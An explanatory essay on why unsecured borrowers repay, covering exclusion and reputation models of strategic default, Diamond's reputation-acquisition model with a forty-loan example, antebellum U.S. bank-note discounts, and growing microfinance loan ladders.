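# Borrower reputation, growing credit lines and strategic default in debt markets

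## Why a borrower repays when no court can force it

Most lending relies on the law. A bank that lends against a house can take the house if the owner stops paying, and when a company can't pay its creditors, a bankruptcy court divides what it owns among them. Unsecured debt, such as credit-card balances, loans made over mobile phones and much of microfinance (small loans to people whom banks rarely serve), gives the lender no such asset to take. The lender can still sue, but a lawsuit over a small loan to a poor household usually costs more than the loan.

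Sovereign debt, the debt of national governments, is even harder to enforce. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, treat weak enforcement as its defining feature and add that lessons from it often apply to private credit markets where enforcement is poor. A creditor can sue a government in that government's own courts, but they may refuse the case. Courts in the creditor's country have often refused too, on the ground that one state does not sit in judgment on another. A creditor who wins must still find something to seize, as Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) point out in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*. Weidemaier and Gulati, in *Sovereign Debt and the “Contracts Matter” Hypothesis*, describe governments as hard, but not impossible, to sue. The law therefore still matters, but it can't explain on its own why so much of this debt gets repaid.

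Governments sometimes default on their debts. At the end of 1935, according to figures that Eaton and Gersovitz reproduce, 77 percent of the Latin American dollar loans in American hands were behind on interest. The share was 100 percent for Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, but only 24 percent for Argentina, which faced the same world slump. Private lenders then largely stayed away from the governments of poor countries until around 1970. Their lending grew quickly once they returned, and long-term debt to private creditors in 96 developing countries rose from $32 billion in 1972 to $161 billion in 1978. Governments still default often enough for the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England to publish yearly estimates of the sums involved. Beers, Ndukwe and Berry (2025) report in *BoC–BoE Sovereign Default Database* that these sums fell in the latest edition.

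Lenders keep lending money that they could not recover by force, and borrowers mostly repay it. Economists have tried to explain why this arrangement lasts and when to expect it to fail.

### Unwilling or unable

A borrower who defaults from inability doesn't have the money, while one who defaults strategically could pay but is better off not paying. Research on mortgages relies on the same distinction. Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues separate owners who can no longer pay from owners who can pay but stop, typically because the house is now worth less than the loan.

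In practice, it is hard to separate borrowers who can't repay from those who choose not to. Eaton and Gersovitz observe that a government is strictly unable to pay only if its obligations exceed all the foreign currency it could raise by any conceivable means. Short of that, a government that defaults has chosen to spend the money at home. Even a government past that point chose earlier to borrow an amount it might not be able to repay. Similarly, a household that defaults when it could pay by selling its only cow or taking its children out of school is strictly making a choice, but the alternative is so bad that most people would call the household unable to pay.

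Still, hardship doesn't explain every default. Aguiar and Amador report work by Tomz and Wright on 175 countries, in which output was on average 1.6 percentage points below trend when a default began. But more than a third of the 169 defaults began with income at or above trend, and countries often kept paying when income fell below it. A bad year is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for default. This doesn't prove that the defaults at or above trend were strategic, since a country with normal income may have borrowed far too much.

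### The repayment condition

A market stallholder who buys her goods on credit has a payment due today and enough cash to make it. What would make her pay?

If a borrower repays, she gives up the sum due today and keeps a clean record. The value to her of the future that follows is her continuation value. If she defaults, she keeps the money but becomes a known defaulter, and the value to her of that future is her outside option. She may also suffer a sanction, which is any harm from default other than lost access to credit, such as having goods seized or suppliers refusing to deal with her. The discount factor β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much weight she gives the next period relative to this one. If her β is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents to her now.

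Paying leaves her with β × continuation value, less the sum due. Defaulting leaves her with β × outside option, less the sanction. Put the two side by side, rearrange, and she repays if

**sum due ≤ β × (continuation value − outside option) + sanction**

Suppose her future is worth $2,000 with a clean record and $1,000 without one, β is 0.9, and a default would cost her $100 in sanctions. The right-hand side is then 0.9 × ($2,000 − $1,000) + $100, or $1,000. She repays if she owes $600 but defaults if she owes $1,500, even if she has $1,800 on hand. Only the size of the debt differs between the two cases, since her honesty, patience and record are the same.

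*A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* gives three reasons why a government might repay: lenders could seize collateral, a good record makes later borrowing easier, and lenders could obstruct the country's trade and financial dealings. Seizure and obstruction are sanctions. The benefit of easier borrowing is the gap between continuation value and outside option, which Eaton and Gersovitz explain using a country with good and bad harvests. The country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones because it expects more bad years. If it defaults, lenders refuse it further credit (exclusion), so it can no longer borrow when harvests are bad. In the simplest version, where good and bad years alternate predictably, a country with wider swings in its harvests has more to lose from exclusion and can safely borrow more.

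The right-hand side also limits lending. Lenders who knew all the numbers would never let more than $1,000 fall due, so the trader would never default. Eaton and Gersovitz draw the same conclusion for governments: the threat of default can severely restrict lending even when nobody defaults. In their model, where the future is predictable, default occurs only if lenders misjudge the borrower, for example by not knowing what it owes elsewhere.

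A lender can't make up for the risk of default simply by charging a higher interest rate. If the trader borrows $900 at 10 percent, she owes $990 and repays it, but at 25 percent she owes $1,125 and defaults. The higher rate increases her debt without increasing what she loses by defaulting. It can compensate lenders for occasional defaults only if something else makes borrowers repay at least some of the time.

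The dollar amounts stand for what money is worth to the borrower, which varies. A thousand dollars matters more in a famine than after a good harvest, so Eaton and Gersovitz expect the temptation to default to be strongest when income is low. Bad times can therefore produce strategic defaults as well as defaults from inability to pay, and outsiders will have trouble telling the two apart.

The other caution comes from Bolton, Gulati and Panizza (2022), who report in *Sovereign Debt Puzzles* that when economists put realistic numbers into models of government debt, exclusion by itself supports almost no borrowing, because uneven consumption does a country rather little harm. Modellers now usually add a loss of output after default, which is a sanction in the terms used above. This brings the models closer to the facts, but they still allow less debt than governments carry, and nobody is sure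 what causes the loss. The condition is better used to keep track of what matters than to calculate a country's debt limit.

### Four ways for it to fail

A borrower who has always repaid can stop for any of four reasons. The table starts from the trader's $600 debt and changes one thing at a time, with the sanction fixed at $100.

| What changes | Sum due | β | Continuation value | Outside option | Most she will repay | What she does |
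|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $600 | 0.9 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Repays |
| The sum due grows | $1,500 | 0.9 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Defaults |
| The future shrinks | $600 | 0.9 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $550 | Defaults |
| The outside option improves | $600 | 0.9 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $550 | Defaults |
| The borrower changes | $600 | 0.4 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 | Defaults |

Growth in the sum due is the easiest to predict, since the lender sets the size of the loan. But a lender can easily let the sum grow too large. Many lenders raise the limit after each repayment, so the loan that finally breaks the condition goes to a customer who has repaid every smaller one.

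A borrower has less reason to protect its record when it expects to need less credit later. The extreme case in Eaton and Gersovitz is a country that plans to borrow for a while and then never again. It will borrow as long as new loans exceed its payments and repudiate the debt once that reverses, so lenders who foresee this won't lend to it at all. A milder case is a fast-growing country, which may be a worse risk than its prospects suggest because it expects to be rich enough not to need lenders later.

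A borrower with a better outside option loses less by defaulting. A government with reserves, or with dams that protect the harvest, depends less on loans to get through a drought. A household may go to another lender nearby. Ghosh and Ray (2016), in *Information and Enforcement in Informal Credit Markets*, study lenders who do not share credit histories, so a defaulter can start again elsewhere as if new. Tight limits on first loans can then partly substitute for a shared blacklist, because a defaulter who starts again can borrow only small sums. Sanctions that weaken over time also reduce what a borrower loses by defaulting.

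Finally, the borrower itself may change. In the table, the trader becomes less patient. A government can change more abruptly, through an election or a coup, and the new leaders inherit its debts and repayment record. Some borrowers may also never have weighed repayment against default. In these models, a commitment type always repays, whether or not the condition holds, while an opportunistic type repays only as long as that leaves it better off than defaulting. If an opportunistic type replaces a commitment type, lenders may not notice until a payment is large enough to be worth refusing.

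### Two meanings of reputation

Bolton and colleagues, like much of the field, call Eaton and Gersovitz's account a reputation model. In its basic form, the country repays because it will lose access to credit if it doesn't. Lenders already know the country's character, so they learn nothing new about it from its record. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, distinguish this use of "reputation" from another, in which a reputation is what others believe about a trait they can't observe.

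The difference affects how much evidence a clean record provides. Under a plain threat of exclusion, the trader repays only while the condition holds, so lenders have no more reason to trust her after her hundredth repayment than after her first. Mailath and Samuelson make the general point that if the game ahead looks the same after every history, past good conduct gives no reason to expect more of it now.

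A bare threat to cut off future credit may also fail to secure repayment. Suppose everyone knows which loan will be the last. The trader would default on it because she has no future credit to protect, so nobody makes it. She then has no reason to repay the loan before it either, and the same reasoning rules out every loan back to the first. Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox unravels in the same way. A firm with branches in many towns faces a new rival in each, one after another. A price war in an early town might scare off later rivals, but the firm won't bother fighting in the last town, so fighting in the one before achieves nothing, and so on back to the first. Without a known end, the threat can work, but it need not. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, show that an endless version of the game has one equilibrium in which the firm would fight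 every rival and another in which it never fights anyone. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone.) Which one occurs depends on what everybody expects.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, solved this problem by supposing that rivals slightly suspect the firm is of a type that always fights. In Kreps and Wilson's worked example, rivals start with a one-in-ten suspicion that the firm likes price wars. A rival gains half a unit if it enters unopposed and loses half a unit if the firm fights. With a hundred towns, the first 97 rivals stay out. Even a firm that hates price wars would fight any of the first 96 that did enter, because giving in once would reveal its type, and it might give in only near the end.

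A type here is a lasting trait that others cannot see, such as patience, honesty or a taste for fighting, and a reputation is what others currently believe about that trait, based on past behavior. Milgrom and Roberts named credit among the relationships where they expected such reputations to form, and Diamond (1989) applied the idea to debt markets in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*. It is clearer to use "reputation" only for this belief and call the other mechanism "exclusion", though both can affect the same borrower.

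Lenders can learn about a borrower's type from a good repayment record only if an opportunistic borrower would have behaved differently. Suppose lenders think that one new borrower in ten is a commitment type, who always repays. If an opportunistic borrower would have had a 50 percent chance of defaulting on each loan, five repayments in a row raise lenders' belief that the borrower is a commitment type from 10 percent to about 78 percent. If the loans were so small that an opportunistic borrower would have repaid every one, the belief stays at 10 percent however many loans the borrower repays. Economists call this pooling, meaning that different types act alike and so can't be told apart by their actions.

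Outsiders face much the same problem as lenders do when a company developing AI systems has so far kept its safety promises, many of them voluntary. The company may have kept them because it is the kind of company that keeps its promises, or because breaking them has not yet been to its advantage. The difference starts to matter as the stakes rise and the company gains alternatives.

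## How a clean record can make a borrower safer

A repayment record helps lenders judge what kind of borrower they have. It can also change how the borrower behaves, because a good record brings cheaper credit, which gives the borrower more to lose. Diamond built a model of debt markets around this second effect, in which a borrower can behave badly at first and well later. In most earlier models, reputation had its strongest effect at the start. In Kreps and Wilson's model, for instance, a chain store is ready to fight entrants from the first town, when it has the most future business to protect.

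### Three borrowers who look alike

Every borrower in the model needs one dollar each period to run a project. Safe-only borrowers have a project that always returns a fixed sum, G. Risky-only borrowers have a project that returns a larger sum, B, with probability Π, and otherwise nothing. Choosers pick one of these two projects each period. The risky project returns ΠB on average, which is less than lenders could earn without taking any risk, so no lender would knowingly finance it.

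Lenders know how common each kind of borrower is but can't tell which kind a particular borrower is. They see only whether the borrower has ever defaulted, not which project it picks or what the project earns, so a chooser who gambled and won has the same record as one who played safe. The safe-only borrower serves as the commitment type, though it always repays only because its project can't fail. The chooser is the opportunistic type.

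Lenders can't see income, so they need some way to make borrowers repay. In the model, they can liquidate a borrower who pays less than the face value, which is the loan plus interest. Liquidation destroys whatever the project produced and leaves both sides with nothing, so any borrower who has the money pays. Borrowers in the model therefore default only when they can't pay. Choosers act strategically earlier, when they decide how likely that is to happen.

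A borrower who defaults never gets another loan. Lenders don't have to coordinate on this or commit to it in advance, because lending to a defaulter loses money. A safe-only borrower never defaults, so a defaulter must be risky-only or a chooser. Loans to a risky-only borrower lose money. A known chooser would gamble on its last loan, so no one would make that loan. It would then have no reason not to gamble on the loan before, and so on back to the first, as with the market trader. A chooser can therefore borrow only as long as lenders think it might be safe-only.

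### When playing safe pays

Suppose a chooser will owe a face value of R at the end of the period. Let V be its continuation value at that moment, after it has repaid and kept a clean record, with later periods already discounted. Its outside option is zero because nobody lends to a defaulter.

If the chooser takes the safe project, it ends up with G − R + V for certain. If it takes the risky one, it gets B − R + V with probability Π and nothing otherwise, or Π(B − R + V) on average. Playing safe is at least as good when

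G − R + V ≥ Π(B − R + V)

and collecting the terms in R and V gives

**R − V ≤ (G − ΠB) / (1 − Π)**

The left side is the net cost of repaying, since the borrower pays R but keeps a record worth V. Gambling becomes more attractive as this cost rises, because a gambler bears it only if the gamble succeeds, while a borrower who plays safe always bears it. On the right side, G − ΠB is the average output lost by gambling, and 1 − Π is the added chance of default.

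This rule and the repayment condition in the previous section both compare a debt with the value of the future. The repayment condition applies to a borrower who already has the cash, while this rule applies earlier, when the borrower is deciding whether to take care to have it.

In a numerical example, lenders can get back $1.10 on each dollar without risk. The safe project returns $1.20, and the risky one returns $1.60 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 80 cents on average. The right side of the rule is then (1.20 − 0.80) / 0.5, or 0.80. If there were only one loan, V would be zero and the chooser would gamble even at a face value of $1.10, the lowest that lenders could accept. Playing safe would leave it with 10 cents and gambling with 25 cents on average, so only the value of future borrowing can make it choose the safe project. When it gambles, the lender gets back 55 cents on average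 instead of $1.10.

### Forty loans

Now suppose the market lasts 40 periods, everyone knows when it will end, and the discount factor β is 0.8. At the start, 15 percent of borrowers are risky-only and nearly all the rest are safe-only. There are too few choosers for their conduct to affect interest rates.

Competition holds lenders to the $1.10 per dollar that they could earn without risk. Of 2,000 first loans, 300 go to risky-only borrowers, and 150 of those fail. The 1,850 borrowers who repay must return $2,200 between them, which comes to $1.189 each. In the second period those 1,850 borrow again, and only 150 of them are risky-only. Seventy-five fail, so the other 1,775 must return $2,035, or $1.146 each. The third loan costs $1.124. In general, if f is the share of risky-only borrowers at the start and r is the riskless return, the face value of loan t is

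R(t) = r × (1 − f + fΠ^(t−1)) / (1 − f + fΠ^t)

which falls toward r as t grows. The rate falls through selection alone. Risky-only borrowers keep dropping out, so a borrower who remains is more likely to be safe-only, whether or not anybody has become more careful.

The continuation values come from working backward. At the start of the last period, a clean record is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × ($1.60 − $1.10), or 20 cents, which is the discounted value of one final gamble. That figure goes into the calculation for the period before, and so on back to the first loan. The table compares each result with the threshold of 0.80.

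| Loan | Risky-only share of borrowers | Face value (R) | Continuation value (V) | R − V | Chooser's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | $1.189 | $0.337 | 0.852 | Risky |
| 2 | 8.1% | $1.146 | $0.368 | 0.778 | Safe |
| 3 | 4.2% | $1.124 | $0.384 | 0.740 | Safe |
| 20 | About 0 | $1.100 | $0.398 | 0.702 | Safe |
| 37 | About 0 | $1.100 | $0.312 | 0.788 | Safe |
| 38 | About 0 | $1.100 | $0.280 | 0.820 | Risky |
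| 39 | About 0 | $1.100 | $0.200 | 0.900 | Risky |
| 40 | About 0 | $1.100 | $0 | 1.100 | Risky |

On the first loan, gambling is worth 37.4 cents to a chooser and playing safe is worth 34.8 cents, so choosers gamble. Half of them fail and never borrow again. The others get a second loan on better terms and can expect the terms to keep improving. Playing safe is now worth 42.2 cents and gambling 41.1 cents, because the sum due has fallen by about 4 cents and the value of a clean record has risen by about 3 cents. These borrowers therefore switch to playing safe and do so on 36 loans in a row.

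High interest rates encourage a new borrower to take risks in two ways. It owes more today, and a clean record isn't worth much to it yet because its next few loans will also be expensive. Both problems ease with each repayment. Diamond proves that as long as rates keep falling, a borrower that can choose between safe and risky projects will, once it starts choosing safe ones, continue until near the end of its borrowing horizon. Before then, a high rate is the only reason to choose the risky project, and that reason doesn't return once the rate is low enough.

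Choosers who survive the first loan were no more careful than those who failed, but the clean record they got by luck makes them careful afterwards. This works only because lenders can't see the gamble. If they could, as Diamond notes, a borrower caught gambling once could never pass for safe-only again. A borrower who didn't behave well from the first loan would then never have a reason to.

### The last three loans

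Near the end, future loans are again worth too little to keep a chooser careful. A chooser about to take loan 38 has only two more to look forward to, worth 28 cents. Of every 100 choosers who reach this point, each with 37 repayments and no defaults, about 87 default before the market closes. Choosers are so rare in the pool that a clean record is still an accurate guide to the average borrower, though a very poor guide to a chooser. Lenders therefore charge choosers $1.10 throughout, the rate for a borrower who cannot fail.

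In this example the endgame takes up three loans whether the market lasts for 40 periods or 400. Diamond shows more generally that if reputation ever matters, the endgame stays within a fixed length no matter how far off the end is. Lenders keep lending even in the last period, when most surviving borrowers are safe-only, so credit doesn't unravel all the way back. As long as lenders do this, a chooser can gain by keeping its record clean until shortly before the end.

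If choosers are common, lenders won't make a loan on which they expect all of them to gamble. Suppose half of the surviving borrowers were choosers and they all gambled on the same loan. A quarter of the loans would fail, so lenders would need $1.10 / 0.75, about $1.47, from each borrower who repaid. A safe project earns only $1.20, so lending would stop. In Diamond's solution, some choosers start gambling earlier than others. For several periods they are indifferent between the two projects, and defaults reduce their number until lenders can afford to finance the borrowers who are left. With the numbers used here, the face value that keeps choosers indifferent is $1.12 on every loan in those periods except the last. Established borrowers would therefore face slightly higher rates before the end.

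That correction works only if lenders know when the borrowing will end. A chooser that privately expects to stop borrowing after three more loans has the same reason to gamble as one in a market about to close, but its lenders have no reason to raise the rate.

### How much has to be right

Gambling first and playing safe later is one of four possible outcomes in the model, and in the example it requires fairly specific numbers. Choosers play safe from the first loan if β is 0.9 instead of 0.8, and never play safe if it is 0.7. If 10 percent of borrowers are risky-only instead of 15 percent, R − V on the first loan is 0.798, just under the threshold, so choosers play safe from the start. If more than one in six borrowers were risky-only, the first face value would be above $1.20, which even a safe-only borrower couldn't pay, so nobody would get a loan.

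In Diamond's model, reputation can matter only if playing safe forever at the riskless rate is worth more than gambling at that rate until the first default. In the example, playing safe is worth 40 cents and gambling about 33 cents. If the gap were much wider, choosers would be careful from the start, and with no gap they would never be careful. They gamble first and turn careful later only if the gap is moderate and there are enough bad borrowers to make the first loans expensive. A higher riskless rate, a larger prize from gambling or a smaller return on the safe project also makes early gambling more likely.

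Whatever the exact numbers, the model predicts that an established firm may turn down a gamble that a new firm takes, even though the project is identical. New firms should also be the ones that accept restrictive loan terms or borrow from a bank that monitors them. Diamond developed this idea further in a 1991 paper on monitoring.

### New banks and their notes

American banking before the Civil War offers a test, because hundreds of new borrowers entered the market and their debts had published prices. From 1837 to 1863 the federal government issued no paper money, and private banks printed their own. A bank note was a promise to pay the holder in gold or silver on demand at the issuing bank. Around 1,500 of these currencies circulated at a time, according to Gorton (2013), *The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking*.

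A bank note usually passed for less than its face value away from the city where it was issued. A $10 note from a Boston bank might buy only $9.50 worth of goods in New York. Anyone who accepted it at that price and took it back to Boston would gain 50 cents if the bank could still pay. The discount worked like an interest rate, with the bank as the borrower and the holder of the note as the lender. Newspapers called bank note reporters listed the discounts, usually every month, and shopkeepers checked them before accepting a note. One Philadelphia reporter, *Van Court's Counterfeit Detector and Bank Note List*, covered 3,089 banks across the United States and Canada.

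Gary Gorton used this market to test Diamond's theory in *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* (1996). He studied new banks that first issued notes between 1838 and 1860. The theory predicts that their notes would trade at a larger discount than those of otherwise similar banks with credit histories, and that the difference would shrink as holders saw which banks could pay. Gorton found both the excess discount and its decline for the banks that survived. Holders also got more precise information about the banks as the telegraph and the railroad spread.

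The excess discount made redeeming a new bank's notes more profitable, so holders had more reason to take them back and find out whether the bank could pay. *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* uses this to explain why the system did not suffer badly from "wildcat banking", in which banks issued far more notes than they could redeem. Diamond's lenders cannot demand early repayment and must wait until the end of the period to find out whether they will get their money. Some of the discipline on new banks may therefore have come from holders who could demand gold at any moment, and not from the banks' desire to protect their reputations.

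The evidence is also stronger on prices than on conduct. In the forty-loan example, selection alone brings face values down, so they follow the same path whether choosers gamble or play safe. The discounts on surviving banks' notes could similarly have shrunk without any bank becoming more careful. Falling discounts do show that lenders learned and that a good record became valuable. To show that banks responded by taking fewer risks, one would have to compare how the same banks used their money when they were new and once they were established.

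Matthew Jaremski's *Bank-Specific Default Risk in the Pricing of Bank Note Discounts* (2011) also supports the view that the market judged banks individually. It finds that discounts on individual banks' notes in New York City and Philadelphia responded almost exclusively to factors that made a bank more likely to default, such as falling bond prices and undiversified portfolios. Holders had good reason to care about default risk, since losses on notes reached 5 percent in some years.

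Banknote prices were less orderly in a crisis. *A Case Study in Banknote Pricing During Financial Chaos* (Deacle and Economopoulos, 2024) examines Illinois in 1861, when the Civil War drove down the value of the southern state bonds that backed many of the state's notes. Wright Brothers, a private banking firm, published weekly note prices for more than 100 banks over 20 weeks. These prices weren't very sensitive to the market value of the bonds behind each bank's notes. A bank's reputation was one of the main reasons its notes were priced differently from others, along with market risk and risks specific to the bank. Reputation therefore still affected prices as collateral collapsed in value, though it may have had too much influence.

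Another doubt concerns how far the notes travelled. Gorton's method treats a note as a bond whose maturity is the time it takes to return the note to the bank that issued it. A later estimate by Gorton and two co-authors puts that time at 23.3 days. Bodenhorn (2023), in *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes*, calculates that this would let a note get as far as 233 miles from its bank, at 20 miles a day out and back. But the records of a small note broker and two reports on Pennsylvania banks from the 1840s show that most notes stayed within about 50 miles of their banks and few got as far as 200 miles. Notes from banks 50 miles away traded in Philadelphia at an average discount of 0.67 percent, and the median discount was zero.

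Bodenhorn concludes that researchers may need new models of note pricing. The comparison of new banks with older banks in the same place probably still holds despite this criticism, since distance affects both equally. But some quoted prices for distant banks may be based on very few trades, and most people who used a bank's notes lived close enough to know something about it without consulting a price list.

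### When credit gets too easy

*Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets* (Asano, 2016) adds imperfections in financial markets to Diamond's model and finds that falling interest rates and rising pledgeability can cause discipline to collapse over time. Pledgeability is the share of a project's income that a borrower can credibly promise to lenders. Better accounting or stronger legal protection for investors would increase it.

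The paper grew out of a question about the financial crisis that began in 2007. According to Asano's project summary in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, many people had expected firms to limit their risks so that they could keep raising money from investors. Asano attributes the failure of that discipline to the development of financial markets and low interest rates worldwide. Concern for reputation makes people careful only if careful conduct improves their reputation. In a companion model that the summary also describes, stronger investor protection leads managers to take more risk because they hope to improve their reputations by earning higher returns.

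The result on interest rates is surprising because a lower riskless rate has the opposite effect in Diamond's original model. It reduces what borrowers owe and makes future loans more valuable, which encourages them to play safe. But the model also suggests how easy credit could eventually undo this effect. Lenders refuse a defaulter because lending to a known gambler loses money. If the riskless return falls far enough, or if lenders can claim enough of a gambler's winnings, such loans become profitable. Diamond notes that when even risky projects are worth financing, lenders respond to a default by raising the rate instead of cutting the borrower off. Borrowers then have less reason to avoid default.

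Asano shows, on purely theoretical grounds, that two developments borrowers and investors would normally welcome can weaken reputation. This is a good reason to doubt that discipline observed in one period will last into the next. Whether these developments weakened reputation before 2007 is an empirical question.

### What the model leaves out

In Diamond's model, borrowers default only when a project fails, because the threat of liquidation stops them from running off with the money. Many real borrowers without collateral can keep at least some of the cash. Borrowers in the model also can't save, so they never become rich enough to do without lenders. Every lender can see their defaults, so they can't start again elsewhere, and a borrower's type never changes.

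The model's most important omission is growth in loan size. A borrower gets one dollar in period 40, just as in period 1, and the interest falls as the record lengthens. A more trusted borrower therefore owes less, and until the end approaches, the temptation to gamble does not grow with trust. Fixed loan size is convenient for the theory, but in much actual lending the reward for repaying is a bigger loan.

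Suppose that in period 20 of the example, a lender rewards a chooser's clean record with a single $2 loan, which doubles the size and returns of both projects, and that later loans go back to $1. The chooser now owes $2.20, but its record is still worth only about 40 cents. Even after 18 careful loans in a row, it would gamble on this one, because gambling would leave it with 70 cents on average, compared with 60 cents from playing safe.

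## How growing loans postpone default

The loan in Diamond's model is always one dollar, but lenders to poor households usually start a new customer on a small loan and offer a larger one after each repayment. Economists call this a credit ladder, or progressive lending. VoxDev's *Microfinance Issue2 Event Slideshow* (2024) lists growing loans among the standard features of classic microcredit, along with frequent instalments and joint liability within a group of borrowers. Most microfinance lenders also permanently exclude defaulters, according to *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* (2018).

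Lenders have two reasons to start with small loans and increase them as borrowers repay. Some applicants would never repay anything, and a small first loan lets lenders identify them while losing little money. The prospect of larger loans also gives everyone else a reason to repay the small ones, since a borrower who defaults early forfeits all the later loans.

The two purposes conflict. If the promise of a large loan is attractive enough, even people who don't intend to repay it will repay small loans to get it. The lender then learns little from the small repayments.

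### Climbing to the largest loan

Suppose a lender offers a market trader $25, then $50, then $100 for as long as she keeps repaying. She spends each loan on goods and sells them within the period for 20 percent more than they cost. The lender charges no interest, so a $100 loan leaves her with $20 if she repays. If she defaults, she keeps all $120, but no one ever lends to her again. She faces no other sanction, and her outside option is worth nothing. Her business never fails, so any default is strategic.

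A trader with a discount factor β of 0.8 owes $100. If she defaults now, she keeps $120. If she repays forever, she earns $20 a period, which has a present value of 20 / (1 − 0.8), or $100. Repaying once more and defaulting next period is worth 20 + 0.8 × 120, or $116. Both are less than $120, so she does best to default now.

Even so, she repays the smaller loans. Defaulting on $50 would bring her $60, while repaying it and then defaulting on $100 is worth $10 + 0.8 × $120, or $106. One step earlier, defaulting on $25 would bring her $30, while continuing is worth $89.80. A more patient trader, with a β of 0.9, values $20 a period forever at $200, and so never defaults.

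| Sum due | Value of defaulting now | Value of repaying, β = 0.8 | Choice, β = 0.8 | Value of repaying, β = 0.9 | Choice, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $30 | $89.80 | Repays | $176 | Repays |
| $50 | $60 | $106 | Repays | $190 | Repays |
| $100 | $120 | $116 | Defaults | $200 | Repays |

How fast do loans have to grow to keep the impatient trader paying? Let g be her gain per dollar borrowed, L the current loan and L′ the next one. Repaying now and defaulting next time is at least as good as defaulting now when

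gL + β(1 + g)L′ ≥ (1 + g)L

Subtracting gL from both sides and rearranging gives

**L′ / L ≥ 1 / (β(1 + g))**

If β is 0.8 and g is 0.2, the right side is 1 / 0.96, or about 1.042, so she will wait for the next loan if it is at least 4.2 percent larger than this one. The ladder in the example doubles the loan each time, which is far above that minimum.

At the top, the loan no longer grows. Repaying for ever is worth gL / (1 − β) and defaulting is worth (1 + g)L, so she keeps repaying only if

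**β ≥ 1 / (1 + g)**

which here means a β of at least 0.833. The size of the loan has dropped out. If the ladder stopped at $50, the impatient trader would default on $50, and if it stopped at $1,000 she would default there. What matters is that the loan has stopped growing and she has nothing better to wait for.

In principle, if each loan were 5 percent larger than the last forever, the borrower would never have a reason to default. But a first loan of $25 would grow to more than $3,000 by the hundredth, and she would still have to earn 20 percent on all of it. Eventually her market stall couldn't use more stock, or the lender wouldn't risk more money on one customer.

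A pause in loan growth doesn't necessarily trigger default either. If the impatient trader's loans stayed at $50 but she knew they would eventually double, she would repay as many as eight of them for the chance to default on $100.

Charging interest makes repayment slightly harder to sustain. Suppose the lender charged 10 percent and the trader still netted 20 percent after paying it. Loans would then have to grow by 5.8 percent to postpone her default, and she would need a β of at least 0.846 to keep repaying once loans stopped growing. The two traders would behave as before.

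### What a small repayment reveals

Suppose that of every 100 new borrowers, 30 default on any loan they get, 35 are impatient (β = 0.8) and 35 are patient (β = 0.9). The lender knows these proportions but can't tell which type a given borrower is.

| Record so far | Borrowers with this record | Chance that one of them is patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35% |
| Repaid $25 | 70 | 50% |
| Repaid $25 and $50 | 70 | 50% |
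| Repaid $25, $50 and one loan of $100 | 35 | 100% |

The first repayment is informative because it rules out the 30 borrowers who always default. The second adds no information because all 70 remaining borrowers repay the $50 loan, half because they are patient and half because they want to default on the $100 loan instead. This is called pooling, and adding ten more steps between $25 and $100 would not prevent this. Each borrower would have a much longer clean record, but the chance that she was patient would still be 50 percent.

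The ladder saves the lender money. If the lender lent everyone $100 straight away, 65 borrowers would default and it would lose $6,500. With the ladder, it loses $750 on the initial loans and $3,500 when loans first reach $100, or $4,250 in all. But the entire saving comes from the 30 borrowers who would default on a loan of any size. The impatient borrowers still take $100 each, two periods later.

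Even repayment of the $100 loan separates patient borrowers from impatient ones only because borrowers know that the loan won't grow further. If the lender announced that a $200 loan would follow, impatient borrowers would repay the $100 too, since waiting would be worth $212 to them and defaulting only $120. The lender couldn't tell the two groups apart until the $200 fell due. It might instead keep everyone's loan at $50 for a while, so that impatient borrowers default while the sums are small. That works if they believe $50 is the limit. Once they notice that customers who keep paying get larger loans later, they will keep repaying until the loans grow again.

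The 35 who repay $100 are also opportunistic types, not honest ones. They repay because at a β of 0.9 the present terms make it worthwhile. A patient trader would default on $100 if her life after default were worth more than about $89, or if her gain on each loan fell below about 11 percent. The lender has learned only that she is patient enough to repay on these terms.

### Lending in the expectation of default

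Several economists have built models in which growing loans end in default. In a model with just two loans, Armendáriz de Aghion and Morduch (2000), in *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending*, set out the incentive in its barest form. A borrower's project returns π if it succeeds, and she can then repay the amount due, R, or take the money and run. If she runs, she gets no second loan. With the same discount factor β as before, she repays the first loan when

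π − R + βπ ≥ π, or **R ≤ βπ**

She defaults on the second loan with certainty, because nothing comes after it.

A larger second loan raises the most the bank can collect on the first. If the project returns $120 and β is 0.8, the limit is $96. If the second loan is 20 percent larger and returns $144, the limit rises to about $115. A rival lender lowers the limit. If a defaulter has an even chance of getting her second loan elsewhere, it falls from $96 to $48. Armendáriz de Aghion and Morduch also let the borrower choose how hard to work. She then works harder when she has more to lose by defaulting, so promising larger loans may reduce defaults by borrowers who can't repay as well as strategic defaults.

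The bank's one repayment has to cover both loans. If each loan is $100 and the project is certain to succeed, the bank must collect at least $200 on the first loan, which at a β of 0.8 requires a project that returns $250. The bank would then do better to keep the money than to make a second loan that it knows it will lose. Armendáriz de Aghion and Morduch acknowledge that the model therefore needs a bank that can commit itself to lending again, and that certain default on the second loan may be unrealistic. If the lending had no fixed end and borrowers were patient enough, strategic default would disappear. So the model helps explain why a borrower repays an early loan, but it is a poor guide to how often she defaults later.

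The order in which a borrower carries out her plans can also matter. Egli (2004), in *Progressive Lending as an Enforcement Mechanism in Microfinance Programs*, finds a strong tendency to split a project into smaller ones and finance them in turn. The less productive parts may have to come first, because if the most profitable part came first, the borrower would have less future profit to lose by defaulting when her first payment fell due. Progressive lending can therefore be inefficient even when everyone repays, because it delays the most profitable work.

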